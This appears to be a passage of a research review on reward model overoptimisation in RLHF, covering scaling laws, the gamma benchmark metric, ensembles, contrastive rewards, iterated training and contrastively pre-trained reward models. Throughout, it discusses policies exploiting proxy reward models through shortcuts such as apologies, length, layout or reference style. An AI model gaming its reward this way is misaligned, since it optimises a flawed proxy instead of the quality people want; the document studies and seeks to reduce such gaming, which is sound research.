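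Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on, and found weak evidence for this. If this held in general, contrastive pre-training could reduce overoptimisation only by lowering the validation loss. However, Wen and colleagues found that reward models of similar accuracy can overoptimise quite differently. The two results are compatible, since Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models all used the same architecture and learned from the same gold model. Contrastive pre-training changes what a reward model has learned before it sees any preferences, so the pattern Gao and colleagues suspected may well not apply to it.

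### Later measurements

The missing formula for data is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their model treats the true qualities of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons gives information about at most 2M responses, and the best of n such draws lies on average at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean. Limiting the KL divergence to K gives a second bound of the same form. Together they limit the gain in true quality to

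σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. By this reasoning, K should grow with log M. A smaller K wastes information, while a larger one mostly invites overoptimisation.

The test of the formula used proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) fitted the peak gold gain with an R² of 0.992. A line in log M fitted almost as well (0.990), and one in √M much worse (0.803). With larger proxies, the difference between the first two was statistically significant but small. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of steeply diminishing returns than of the exact formula. It used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates reinforcement learning, but no trained policies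 or human labels.

If the peak gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), doubling M from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 3%. If a contrastive stage helped as much as that doubling, its effect would be hard to notice. But the theory assumes that all knowledge about quality comes from comparisons, and a contrastive stage is useful precisely if it adds knowledge that the comparisons lack.

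*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) extends the plots to generative reward models, with policies and reward models of several sizes. It does not fit a law to these plots. It is partly unknown how its KL values were originally processed, and some are negative, although a true KL divergence cannot be negative.

### Overoptimisation as a test of benchmarks

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, turned the curves into a single number for each reward model. They fitted the best-of-N formula to both the true score, f, and the reward model's own score, g, and defined

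γ = area between f and g / area under f,

taken over the range of d that they tested. In mathematics the true score can simply be the share of correct answers. They measured γ for 14 public reward models by scoring 1,024 responses to each of 500 problems.

A low γ means that the reward model's score rises in step with true quality, but quality can also keep rising when γ is high. For example, if the score g were always twice the true quality f, γ would be 1 even if f never stopped rising. Still, γ predicted how well policies performed after PPO, with an r² above 0.7. It also predicted best-of-64 results, but some agreement was inevitable because part of that test used the same 500 problems.

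Kim and colleagues then compared γ with accuracy on 16 test sets, each built differently. One followed RewardBench's design for mathematics, which pairs a correct solution written by a person with a wrong one from GPT-4 before its preference training. Accuracy on this test set explained almost none of the variation in γ for the first of two policies.

| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | r² with γ |
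|---|---|---|
| One by a person | One by an early GPT-4 | 0.03 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One by an early GPT-4 | 0.18 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One by a random model | 0.82 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine by random models | 0.94 |
| Three by random models | Three by random models | 0.94 |

In the last two rows, a reward model passes only if it scores every correct solution above every wrong one. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and rewritten ones 407, so a reward model could do well or badly on the first design largely because of length.

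The design that best predicted γ, with an r² near 0.9, had an r² of only 0.74 with PPO results, while other designs exceeded 0.83. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend using γ to check benchmarks but warn against making it the target. Their evidence outside mathematics is more limited. Across nine reward models with best-of-16 selection, a test set built on their design principles predicted coding results better than RewardBench or RM-Bench did, but its r² for safety was not significant.

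### Remedies and their results

The usual precaution against overoptimisation is a KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty made training stop at a lower KL divergence but did not raise the gold score at any given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early. They caution that this result could depend on their settings.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed combining several reward models, because a policy can exploit one model's error less easily if the others do not share it. The combined reward can be the average of their scores or, more cautiously, the minimum. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi write in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) that averaging had brought only limited improvement in that earlier work. In their own experiments, it gave no significant gain over using the latest reward model alone. Both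 the average and the minimum improved considerably when they increased the reward models from 70 to 160 million parameters.

An ensemble cannot correct an error that all its members make. Reward models that share a contrastive stage would probably share its shortcuts, even if each were trained on different preference labels. Varying the negatives in the contrastive stage might help more than varying the labels. Li and colleagues' two caption scorers would be a natural pair to combine because they had nearly equal average accuracy but different strengths, though there seems to be no published test of this.

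Another remedy is called contrastive rewards. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled up to five responses per prompt from the starting policy and subtracted their average score from the reward of each new response. GPT-4 judged the resulting policies, and people decided the cases where it was inconsistent or called a tie. On four test sets, the policies beat ordinary PPO more often than they lost to it, by 6 to 28 percentage points. (The paper gives the helpfulness gap as both 23.0 and 18.5 points. The larger is probably a copying error, since it repeats the figures of a different comparison.) On MT-Bench the gain was negligible, at 6.90 compared with 6.88.

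The subtracted number depends only on the prompt, so it does not change which policy is optimal. Any benefit must therefore come from the course of training, for instance from less noisy updates. The results fit this, since the helpfulness gap over PPO was 2.9 points with one baseline response and 18.5 with five. Shen and colleagues also dropped a common way of scaling rewards, which they had found harmful. If their ordinary PPO runs kept it, part of the improvement may come from that change. Their main results compare finished policies and do not show that true quality peaks later. This kind of subtraction has since become routine through GRPO.

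Collecting new labels as the policy changes addresses the cause more directly. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add b·d·log k to the gold score. By this formula, k rounds that each stop at their peak would give k times the gain of one round, but they expected the formula to stop holding at some point.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of reward model and policy training, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 410-million-parameter policy. Overoptimisation shrank each time but never disappeared, and the gains levelled off after three rounds. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200, whereas in the fourth it stayed positive. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best, as did restarting the policy from its original weights. Policies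 that continued from an overoptimised version mostly failed to recover, so gains do not simply add up across rounds when one round continues past its peak gold score.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes adapting the reward model during training by giving it information from the policy's hidden states. It gives an example of overoptimisation in which the reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. In a small illustration, the hidden states of eight overoptimised responses differed clearly from those of eight normal ones, which suggests that hidden states could at least serve as a warning of overoptimisation.

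### Contrastively pre-trained reward models

Neither Dou and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues appears to have plotted true quality against KL divergence for a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Dou and colleagues compare benchmark scores after training. Fan and colleagues report only the best test result from five epochs, so readers can't tell whether performance fell afterwards.

Fan and colleagues' best-of-N curves come closest to measuring overoptimisation, because N determines the KL divergence and an answer key measures true quality. On GSM8K, the version without the score penalty selected worse answers than random choice by N = 32, where d, the square root of the KL divergence, is 1.58. If its curve had the form that Gao and colleagues found, it peaked at half that distance or less, at N of about 4 or below, which is very early for overoptimisation. The penalty largely prevented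 this, but the curves end at N = 32 and are weak evidence about reinforcement learning, which usually moves a policy much further.

In Nath and colleagues' extended PPO runs, the policy trained against the contrastive reward model kept its lead. However, the contrastive term was part of that model's ordinary preference training, so the result may not apply to a separate contrastive stage.

In theory, contrastive pre-training could move the peak in either direction. POLAR's contrastive stage covers text from many policies, good and bad, so fewer responses should fall outside its training data, which would lower b. But a reward model trained this way learns a density ratio only for text that the sources of positives or negatives sometimes produce. For other text the score can take any value, and optimisation pushes the policy towards text that happens to score highly. Web-trained reward models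 have this problem from the first step, because a chatbot's answers already look quite unlike the second part of a web page.

The objectives also leave room for several known shortcuts.

| Shortcut | Where it could arise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness to the reference | POLAR | Two correct answers changed places when the reference changed, but a near copy of another reference lost to an accurate joke |
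| Style of the models that wrote the references | POLAR | Gains from pre-training the larger model were mostly on tests with language-model judges; no test with matched styles |
| Staying on topic without being right | Web text, captions of other images | Image scorer gained no benchmark accuracy; no policy tested for it |
| Layout that matches the prompt | Web text | Follows from the loss; untested |
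| Length | Web text, altered captions | Two caption scorers had strong and opposite length preferences; untested for web text |

A policy trained against POLAR can learn the tone and layout that the references share, even though it is not given the references and so cannot copy them. Scoring the policies at several points during training, with judges that correct for style, would show how much of the gain comes from this.

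Dou and colleagues could first test for overoptimisation without a trained policy, by applying Kim and colleagues' procedure to their two 7-billion-parameter reward models with references, one with the contrastive stage and one without. Each model would score 1,024 responses to each of 500 mathematics problems, with one reference solution per problem. The models have almost the same preference accuracy, so a clear difference between their curves would mean that the contrastive stage changes robustness in a way that accuracy does not show.
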